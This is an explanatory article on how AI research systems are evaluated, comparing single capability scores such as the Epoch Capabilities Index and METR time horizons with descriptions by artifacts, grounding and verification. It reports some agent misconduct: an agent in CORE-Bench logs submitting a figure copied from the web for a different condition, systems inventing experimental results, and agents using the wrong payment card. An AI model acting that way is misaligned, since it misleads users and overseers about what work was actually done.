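# Describing AI research systems by a single capability score, or by their artifacts, grounding and verification

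## What is an AI research system, and what is a capability score supposed to say about it?

An AI research system is an AI model and surrounding software that together carry out part of the research process, such as searching the literature, running experiments, proving theorems or writing papers. Developers and users often compare these systems by a capability score, a single number that summarises performance on a collection of test tasks. In 2026 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed describing them instead by what they must produce, what kind of evidence they can act on, and what can reject their mistakes.

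Suppose a researcher suspects that a small neural network will make fewer errors on new images if its training slows down towards the end. She gives this hypothesis to a research system and hours later receives a paper with a literature review, an experiment, a table of results and a conclusion.

The central part of the system is a *model*, here a large language model, which is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, and it keeps no record of earlier steps. The *scaffold* is the software that supplies these abilities. It assembles the text that the model receives at each step, runs the searches and programs that the model's output requests, saves the results, retries after errors and ends the run. Many authors call the same software a "harness". *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*,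 a glossary from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, uses "scaffolding" for the prompts and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The scaffold as defined here includes both.

Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio (2026), in *pAI/MSc*, describe a working system close to this example. pAI/MSc is open-source and focuses on machine-learning theory. Its scaffold routes the work through 23 agents, each a model with its own role and instructions. In the authors' experience, turning a strong idea into a solid paper with general-purpose AI tools still takes about a thousand prompts, when it works at all. Their design goal is to reduce that to ten human interventions, and they list the number of interventions among the quantities that a future evaluation should measure.

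By the end of the run, the system has produced reading notes, a plan, experiment code, logs, a results table and the paper itself, each of which is an *artifact*. Suppose the paper reports that the error rate fell from 12% to 9%. That sentence has *grounding* if the two figures come from the logged runs, so that different runs would have led to a different sentence. A language model can also write the same sentence without running any experiments, and a reader couldn't tell the difference from the sentence alone. The *grounding substrate* is the kind of evidence a system can act on. A system that only searches and reads has published papers, the system in the example has papers and executable code, and others have laboratory instruments or a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs step by step.

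A *verifier* is anything that can reject a claim. Rerunning the code can show that the 9% figure is wrong, and a proof assistant can reject a faulty theorem. Neither can check the claim, common in introductions, that nobody has tried the method before. Checking that requires a literature search and probably an expert.

### What the systems do

Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, divide research into ten stages:

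1. finding and sorting literature
2. forming a hypothesis or conjecture
3. designing the study, protocol or proof
4. carrying out the experiment or proof
5. analysis
6. interpretation
7. drafting the manuscript
8. peer review, rebuttal and revision
9. publication and compliance
10. curation after publication

The boundaries between stages are partly a matter of convenience. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, uses five stages, and the Awesome AI Auto-Research Team's *AI for Auto-Research* uses eight, grouped into four phases. Beneventano and colleagues use their list to show which stages a system works on, and warn against reading it as a ranking by autonomy. A system that covers stages 7 and 8 is not a weaker version of one that covers stages 2 to 7, because it has a different job.

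They distinguish four kinds of system, counting only those whose main product is scholarly text. A program that improves code, or a robot laboratory that synthesises compounds, may matter a great deal to science but falls outside their comparison. Section writers produce a single passage with citations, such as a paragraph on related work, and are judged on whether the cited sources support the claims. Literature-review generators turn a body of papers into a long synthesis. They are judged on the choice of papers, the quality of the synthesis, the treatment of contradictions between sources and coherence over the whole document. Full-paper systems are judged on whether the paper's account matches the underlying research. Review and revision systems comment on a draft or edit it, and evaluators assess how specific and useful the criticism is.

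The hypothesis-to-paper system belongs to the third kind, but systems of that kind do different jobs. PaperOrchestra, one of the systems in the survey, writes a paper from an idea summary and a log of finished experiments, so a system that produces a complete paper may not have run any experiments.

### Scoring a model and scoring a system

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is typically the share of tasks done correctly. Some benchmarks need little more than a model. GPQA, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web. Other benchmarks require the system to take actions. GAIA consists of everyday tasks that require tools, and *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 2,400 problems that range from literature search to whole research projects.

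A *single capability score* merges results from many tasks into one number, using methods that range from plain averages to statistical models. A *capability profile* keeps the results separate. In the results Terminal-Bench published for Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a 2026 benchmark for scientific agents, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 in every field except the mathematical sciences, where Claude Fable 5 led with 33.3%. A merged number would hide that exception, which a mathematician would want to know about.

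Published scores usually carry a model's name, but on any task that needs tools, the test measures a model inside a scaffold, and a different scaffold can change the result a good deal. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models in four scaffolds, with the same tasks and limits, and repeated every task four times. On 45 software-editing tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview scored 36.1% and MiniMax M3 scored 30.6% when both ran in the Codex CLI scaffold. In the OpenCode scaffold, MiniMax M3 led 62.8% to 32.2%. On this evidence, which model is better at editing software depends on the scaffold.

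Similar cases led Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) to object, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, to how people read such scores. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. People take such a figure as a measure of the model, of the field's progress, or of the model and scaffold together. The paper argues that only the last reading is well defined, because nobody has separated the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

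They also make the stronger claim that, on long tasks and among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. The evidence for this is less settled. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) found that choosing the best scaffold gained about as much as choosing the best model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives evidence on both sides. Within one scaffold, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised a software score from 49.0% to 73.2%, while GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. The Claude comparison spans model generations, so it doesn't test the claim about models of similar strength, but many real purchasing decisions also span generations.

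The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing, but the uncertainty range (0.004 to 0.577) is too wide for the exact figure to mean much. On CORE-Bench Hard, where the task is to reproduce results from published papers, agreement was 0.85. The ranking there mostly held when the scaffold changed, which is mildly reassuring for anyone comparing models for research. In either case, the paper sensibly recommends using several scaffolds to judge a model, but counting the scaffold as part of what is tested when judging a system that people will use as it stands.

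AstaBench has the most direct evidence on research systems, although its results date from 2025 and newer models have overtaken them. Asta v0, a system built for scientific work, scored highest at 53.0% overall. The next best, at 44.0%, was GPT-5 in ReAct, a simple general-purpose loop that alternates reasoning with tool calls. When Bragg and colleagues replaced earlier models with GPT-5, which has a higher general score, several of their own specialised research systems scored lower, while the plain ReAct agent improved. They suggest that OpenAI may have tuned GPT-5 for ReAct-style work in a way that made it perform worse in other systems.

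Even when we name the whole system, its score can be ambiguous. AstaBench includes a task similar to the running example, in which an agent starts from an idea and must produce code and a written report. The best agents completed up to about 70% of the steps on average. An experiment has around ten steps, and if each succeeds independently with probability 0.7, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7¹⁰, or roughly 3%. The highest rate of completing every step that Bragg and colleagues measured was 5%. Both 70% and 5% are correct scores for agents on this task, but 5% is the relevant one for a researcher who needs a finished experiment.

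### The proposal to do without the single score

Abdelmoneum and colleagues decline to place pAI/MSc by a single "research capability" score. They think it more useful to ask what scholarly artifact a system produces, what it can act on, and what loop of checks keeps errors from accumulating. They therefore describe their own system under three headings:

- its artifact contract, a stated list of the artifacts a run must produce, with the checks each must pass before the run counts as complete;
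- its grounding substrate;
- its verification design, meaning which verifiers the system uses, on which claims, at what stage, and what a failed check triggers.

For the neural-network example, such a description might be that the system must deliver a plan, code, logs and a paper, and that it works from published papers and code it can execute. Before releasing the paper, it reruns the main experiment, and if the results don't match, it returns to the analysis stage. From this description, the researcher can see that the system checked the 9% figure with a rerun but did no comparable check on the claim of novelty. The researcher still can't tell how likely the paper is to be right.

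They avoid the score because the benchmarks behind it test other things. GAIA tests general assistants on practical tasks, GPQA tests scientific question answering, and FrontierScience tests expert reasoning on olympiad-style problems and research-style subtasks. A system can do well on all of them, they write, and still fail to produce a coherent, traceable paper, meaning one where a reader can follow each claim back to its evidence. The model in the example may know a lot about training neural networks, but the scaffold may still lose the logs or let a number from an abandoned run into the results table.

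Conversely, in their view, a system can be good at producing structured manuscripts but narrow in open-ended scientific reasoning. Data-to-paper, one of the systems in the survey by Beneventano and colleagues, shows what strength in producing manuscripts can involve. It links every number in a manuscript to the line of code that produced it. The scaffold around the model does this linking, so the model's GPQA score would not reflect it.

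Abdelmoneum and colleagues contrast their problem with that of AutoResearch, a program that improves the training of a language model by trial and error. AutoResearch edits one file, runs each trial for at most five minutes, and evaluates each change by a single number that measures how well the trained model predicts unseen text. A paper has no such number, because although local correctness is often checkable, the importance of a result may become clear only after years, and a proxy for quality is easy to game once people aim for it.

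The survey makes a similar proposal, describing systems by the stages they cover, the type of artifact they produce and the verifier that governs their main claims. This is not independent support, because the pAI/MSc report's three authors also co-wrote the survey. The ICML version, also called *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, extends the complaint about scores to other summary labels, such as the number of agents or the degree of autonomy. It argues that these labels also fail to specify what a system contributes and what can verify its claims.

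The argument shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a trustworthy paper. A defender of scores could accept this, since many useful measurements fail in some cases. The disagreement is about how often high-scoring systems that people use produce untrustworthy papers, and Abdelmoneum and colleagues give no figures on this. They call for an evaluation that would audit citations, rerun the generated experiments and have experts assess the theorems and manuscripts, over repeated runs on several families of tasks. If high-scoring systems also did better on those checks, the single score would keep much of its value as a guide to which papers to trust.

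## How are single capability scores built, and what do they do well?

Single capability scores exist largely because benchmarks become obsolete. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that models tend to reach the top of a new benchmark within one to three years. After that, the benchmark can't separate a good model from a better one. A benchmark that is too hard can't separate models either. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give the example of GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models that would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger. Many pairs of models also have no result in common, because nobody runs every model on every test.

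Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a published method for putting all models and all benchmarks on one scale. The ECI is probably the most carefully documented single score now in use.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The method gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The score that a model should get on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

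When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 1, the expected score is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, if the ability is 2 units above the difficulty, and about 12% if it is 2 units below. The slope controls how strongly the expected score depends on the gap between ability and difficulty. With a slope of 0.5, an ability 2 units above the difficulty gives an expected score of only about 73%.

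The equation comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. The theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a whole benchmark because question-level results are often unavailable. They point out that, as a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the index.

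Slopes differ a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the public scale. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for ranking models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

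Two models can be compared without a shared test as long as other models connect them. Here is an invented case with three models, two benchmarks and slopes of 1:

| Model | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 88% | no result |
| B | no result | 50% |
| L | 50% | 12% |

If the difficulty of the first benchmark is set to 0, model L's score of 50% on it means that L's ability is also 0. L scored 12% on the second benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above L's ability, or 2. Model A's 88% on the first benchmark puts its ability at 2, and model B's 50% on the second puts B at 2 as well. A and B are therefore equally capable despite their different scores, and A should score about 50% if it is run on the second benchmark.

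A real fit has many connecting models and must also estimate the slopes. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A standard fitting program then adjusted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores matched the actual ones as closely as possible.

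Comparisons between scores from two sets of data are unreliable when few results connect the sets. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of online notes about the organisation, Anthropic runs its own version of the index on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the two sets of data overlap so little.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would change no expected score. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gap means the same anywhere on the scale.

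In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version of the index, which calculates a range of plausible abilities for each model along with a central value. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% probability for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5. These are probabilities that Astra has a higher C, not that it will do better on a particular job.

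### Trends and forecasts

The index is most useful for questions about AI models in general, such as how fast they are improving. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of models that had set a record on release. The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Among non-reasoning models, it had risen by 6 points a year.

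The September line forecast a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on November 9 and scored 174, at the upper edge of that interval. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The result might be an early sign of faster progress, but as Bogaart and colleagues say, it is a single data point.

Straight lines also miss changes in how developers build models. Ho and colleagues found that a line drawn in September 2024 would have underestimated the following year's progress, because reasoning models were just arriving. They also tested a method for detecting such changes from the index. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But in simulations without any change, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating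 an alarm as a reason to investigate.

A later report by Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. Those three mostly reflect programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their efforts. The fourth, an index made from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The 14 points a year therefore does not measure how fast models are improving at every part of research.

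Researchers also use the index as a measuring tool. *Frontier Lag* (2026) uses it to measure how far the AI models tested in 18,574 academic papers lagged behind the best available. The direction of that gap stayed the same on two other scales. Ho and colleagues used their version to estimate how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction each year, but estimates for different model families ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. A single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough for either kind of study. The index works well here largely because an error of a few points for any one model has little effect on the results.

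### METR's time horizon

Epoch AI itself stresses that an index value means little in isolation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, publishes a score in a more familiar unit, time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model should succeed at in half of its attempts. The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

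METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. METR (2026) writes this horizon as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, p the success rate and β the steepness of the curve. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

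Rearranging the formula gives the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch index, with the logarithm of h as the model's ability and the logarithm of the task's length as the difficulty. But METR gets its difficulties by timing people, so its result is in hours, whereas Epoch AI infers them from the models' scores.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, put the time horizon of the best public models in February and March at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. The 12-hour figure has an uncertainty range of 5 to 61 hours. METR thought companies' best internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more for 50% success and 3 to 4 hours for 80%. The 80% horizon is more relevant to someone who wants to leave a system alone with an experiment, and they might want a stricter one still. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because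 measuring it would take many more tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Much stronger models have come out since then, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it released these tasks in January, METR (2026) noted that the latest models already failed relatively few of them. The time horizon thus has the same problem that the Epoch index was meant to solve. Long tasks are also harder to score accurately. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

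METR cautions that the professionals it times have little background on each task, much like a new employee, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do what someone who knows the project well does in 12 hours. Most of the tasks have clear instructions and an automatic check. Models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using the automatic check. A research paper is more like the messier tasks.

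The 50% is also an average. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Still, the time horizon and the index agree closely, which counts in favour of both. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the two on about 60% of the models that METR had measured, and used the rest to check it. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few single benchmarks did better than the index, but on at most 13 models. This is the best evidence for merging benchmarks, because the merged score predicted a result outside its own inputs better than most of the separate tests did.

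### How much do benchmarks have in common?

A merged score predicts well only if models that are good at one test tend to be good at others. Factor analysis measures how far this is true. It identifies a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain the correlations between test scores, and estimates how much of the variation between models each factor explains. If one factor explained everything, all benchmarks would rank the models in the same order.

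An early analysis of this kind is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). Three from 2026 are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*. Zhu counts each reasoning setting of a model separately.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variation explained by the first factor |
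| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

The methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, and 19 models on five tests is a small sample. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure of almost 70% on another dataset. In all five analyses, one factor explains about two thirds or more of the variation.

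Analyses agree less about the second factor than about the first. Ilić and Gignac got a better fit by adding a second, weaker factor for tests of knowledge, reading and writing. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data they used, in which two components explain most of the variation. The first is close to the index. Burnham calls the second "Claudiness" because it describes a profile common among Claude models, with strong coding and weaker vision and mathematics.

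Researchers often keep only the factors that explain more variance than factors from random data would. By this rule, Zhu and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* each found one factor, *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* found up to three, and Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found five. The count depends on the models and tests in the sample. A small sample also makes a weak second factor hard to distinguish from chance, so Zhu's single factor doesn't rule out others.

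Part of the general factor may reflect the passage of time. Newer models tend to be better at everything, and this alone will produce strong correlations in a sample that spans several years. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. In a three-factor version of the analysis, adjusting for date reduced the first factor's share of the variation shared by the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of this drop is very uncertain and its 95% interval includes zero. Even so, a general score is likely to help less in choosing between two models released in the same month than the raw percentages suggest.

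### A test of whether one number is enough

A large first factor shows that one number is informative. Whether it is enough is a stricter question. Take a system whose score is known, and try to predict its result on a new task. One number suffices for that task only if learning which system it is would not improve the prediction. In symbols, with y for the result, C for the score and s for the system, the condition is

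E[y | C, s] = E[y | C]

where E means the expected value given what stands after the bar.

If the index were sufficient, the residuals (the differences between actual and expected scores) would be noise. Ho and colleagues report that expected scores explain an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures somewhat overstate how well the index explains scores, because it was fitted to the same data.

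Some of the residuals also form a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index value implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two developers optimise for different things. It is enough to show that, on these tests, knowing which model was tested adds information beyond its index value.

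Zhu ran a more direct test on four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work. For each one, Zhu hid the scores and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. Release date and model scale explained 46% of the variation, the plain average of the other scores explained 77%, and three separate factors explained 81%. The gain from using three factors instead of the average is small, but its statistical interval excludes zero. It appeared with linear methods and reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall. On this evidence, one number captures most of what is predictable, and a few more add a little. However, the eleven predictors always included the other three professional benchmarks, so hiding all four at once would have been a harder test.

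A score for the model alone also cannot account for the large differences between scaffolds that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured. Zhu's data come from a leaderboard that runs every model in the same scaffold, and Epoch AI publishes one index value per model. Two research systems that use the same model therefore have the same C, even if their scaffolds differ.

Neither Ho and colleagues nor Zhu tested an index against the quality of finished research. Zhu says that both of the paper's tests use only leaderboard data and leave open whether the scores predict performance on realistic, independently assessed professional tasks. The match with METR's time horizon comes closest to such a test, but unlike research papers, most of METR's tasks can be checked automatically.

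The evaluation that Abdelmoneum and colleagues call for would supply much of the missing data. To test a score, it would also have to include several systems that share a model, and the experts would have to grade the papers without knowing which system wrote them. If those systems received reliably different grades, the model's score would not be enough to judge their papers, even if it tracked the general progress of models well.

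## What does one number hide when systems do different jobs?

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why a merged score predicts as much as it does. But a researcher choosing a research system usually has a particular job for it, and two systems with the same score can be good at different jobs. Here are two invented systems with scores from 0 to 1 for searching the literature, running experiments and writing:

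| | Literature | Execution | Writing | Average, equal weights | Average, half on literature | Average, half on execution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| System B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.675 | 0.75 |

In the last two columns, one ability counts for half and the other two count for a quarter each. Equal weights produce a tie. A lab that mainly wants literature reviews should prefer A, and a lab that mainly wants experiments should prefer B. In general, A's lead over B is

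0.3 × (literature weight) + 0.1 × (writing weight) − 0.4 × (execution weight)

so whoever sets the weights decides which system comes first. This can happen without anyone choosing weights deliberately because, as with the Epoch index, the choice of benchmarks already does some of the weighting.

The problem disappears if one system is at least as good as the other at every job, because no set of positive weights can then rank it lower. How much the objection matters therefore depends on how often the ranking of real systems changes from one job to another.

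### Failures that an average can't offset

Averaging also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 0.9 for literature and 0.9 for writing but invents its experimental results, so it scores 0 for execution. Its average is 0.6, the same as for a system that scores 0.6 on everything. A paper with mediocre experiments may still be of some use, but one with invented results is worse than useless because it misleads readers, and good writing makes it more convincing.

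One remedy is to use the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three scores, which is 0 if any score is 0. It also breaks the tie between A and B, at 0.680 to 0.687, so the ranking depends on the method of averaging as well as the weights. But it only exposes a bad score when that score is close to 0. If a system invents its results in one paper out of ten and runs excellent experiments for the other nine, its execution score might be around 0.85. The geometric mean would barely fall, and the user would still have to check all ten papers.

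Scoring each task as right or wrong also hides how much harm a failure does. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that web benchmarks give the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details while attempting the task. In the logs they examined, some agents booked flights with the wrong card.

### Benchmarks that grade different things

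Beneventano and colleagues object to merging research benchmarks because the benchmarks grade different products by different checks. In the earlier example of a paper on neural-network training, ALCE and CiteBench are relevant to the literature review because they test whether sources support the text that cites them. They don't test whether the review cites the right papers or fairly represents disagreements among them. PaperBench, where agents try to replicate recent machine-learning papers, is relevant to the experiments. But it evaluates the replication, so an agent could do well on it and still write an abstract that overstates its results. MMReview evaluates reviews of papers. Benchmarks of this type rely largely on agreement with human reviewers and on how usable the comments are, so a fluent review can score well on both and still miss a fatal flaw in the method.

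In their view, these scores are not points on "a single ladder of manuscript quality". PaperWritingBench comes closer to grading the paper itself. It gives the system an idea summary and an experimental log for each of 200 published AI papers and asks it to write the paper. Since the experiments are already finished, the benchmark can't test whether the system would have run them properly.

In April 2026, Beneventano and colleagues wrote that no benchmark measured three things that matter for a whole paper:

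- whether its sections agree with each other, for instance whether a limitation that emerges late in the work leads to a weaker claim in the abstract;
- whether it deals with contradictions between its sources or smooths them over;
- whether the check behind each claim is strong enough for that kind of claim. Running the code, for example, can't establish a biological mechanism that needs a laboratory experiment.

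The benchmark *DISCERN* (Huang, Tapia-Pacheco and colleagues, September 2026) covers a small part of the first item. It tests whether an agent that notices a problem in an analysis also adjusts its conclusion. In 425 evaluations the agent earned full credit for recognising the problem, but in 126 of these (30%) it earned only half credit for how well its conclusion reflected the limits of the analysis. *DISCERN* grades a report on one analysis at a time, so it doesn't test whether the sections of a full paper agree.

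Merging the scores may still be reasonable, since scores on very different tests can be correlated. But a merged score from these benchmarks is at best indirect evidence about a paper.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Two systems can use the same model for the same job and still work differently. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran three models on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent must get a published paper's code running and report a result from it. The scaffolds included CORE-Agent, which was made for this kind of task; OpenCode, a general open-source scaffold; and the model developers' own scaffolds, Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex CLI for GPT-5.4.

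| Model | Developer's own scaffold | CORE-Agent | OpenCode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 100% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 51.3% | 84.6% |

Reasoning settings varied between some of these runs, and a difference of one or two tasks means little. But GPT-5.4's 44-point gap between Codex CLI and CORE-Agent, both at medium reasoning, is much too large to dismiss on those grounds. CORE-Agent was the best of the three scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.6 and the worst for GPT-5.4.

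The logs help explain the gap. One task was to rerun a classification program. When the program crashed in Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, the agent traced the crash to an overlong file path, changed one setting and got the right result. In CORE-Agent, the data folder was empty because the links to the data were broken. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. Across all runs, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they tried to fix the original code and 68% of the time when they tried to rewrite it from scratch. Agents in Codex CLI tried to fix the original code 82% of the time, compared with 49% for agents in CORE-Agent.

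Equal scores can hide such differences. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but only one of the seven tasks it failed in each was the same. The kinds of failure also differed. Across the three models, 14 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures came from calculating the wrong thing, compared with none of OpenCode's 20. The agents in OpenCode ran out of time, gave up or got stuck on software dependencies. A researcher using OpenCode would therefore mostly lose time, while one using CORE-Agent would more often have a wrong number to catch.

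*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) isolated one part of the scaffold, the strategy for deciding what to try next. It gave six research agents the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and experiment environment. Each agent had 100 steps to improve an existing machine-learning method on each of 18 tasks, and repeated every task three times. The score is the improvement as a share of the distance between the worst and best possible results. The AI Scientist v2, which explores a branching tree of ideas, averaged 0.193, and AutoResearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the result, averaged 0.192.

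The two agents suit different problems despite their near-tie. AutoResearch did well on tasks where small changes often help and stalled on tasks where they rarely do. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts out like AutoResearch and explores more widely once progress stops, and it outperformed both. This result somewhat supports their explanation, though they call it preliminary.

On public leaderboards, the scaffold can matter more than the gaps between top entries. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) looks at models that appear in several scaffolds on the SWE-bench leaderboard for software repair. The median spread between a model's best and worst results is 15.6 percentage points, while the top thirty entries differ by only 8.8. Some of that spread is noise, since repeat entries with the same model and scaffold typically differ by 5.4 points. Teams also put different amounts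 of effort into their entries, so the comparison can't isolate the scaffold's effect.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA's everyday tasks. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable, Claude Opus 4.7, gained the most from the more structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, and its accuracy varied by up to 28 points across scaffolds. This was the opposite of the paper's preregistered prediction that better models would depend less on their scaffolds. Specialisation can matter too. With models from 2025, Kapoor and colleagues found that a scaffold made for the task beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on an earlier version of CORE-Bench, and in 11 of 12 on a software benchmark.

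These results count against giving a model one score and applying it to every system that uses the model, but much less against scoring whole systems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a ranking would hold up on new tasks of the same kind. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold score between 0.935 and 0.994 on nine benchmarks. Rankings of the underlying models, which also have to hold up in new scaffolds, score between 0.148 and 0.841.

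Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem for models. With unlimited tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking would be

M / (M + S/k)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, S is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds better, and k is the number of scaffolds tested. If M and S are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. With five scaffolds, the limit rises to 0.83. A buyer comparing finished systems doesn't face this limit, because a good match between model and scaffold is part of what they are buying. A single ranking serves that buyer well, provided that the benchmark tasks resemble the job.

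### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A system that succeeds on 90% of tasks might fail on the same tenth every time, or fail unpredictably on any of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had four chances and needed only one success, they reached 100%. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best scored 92.4%.

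A small, random error rate would produce a drop of roughly this size, since four independent tries that each have a 97% chance of success will all succeed about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The drop was much larger for some weaker models. Across the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so their error rates don't carry over to ordinary questions. They also tested models without tools or a scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues have more direct, though small-scale, evidence about research work. They ran five agents five more times on the CORE-Bench tasks, and the more accurate agents were also more consistent, so accuracy was a fair guide to consistency in that sample.

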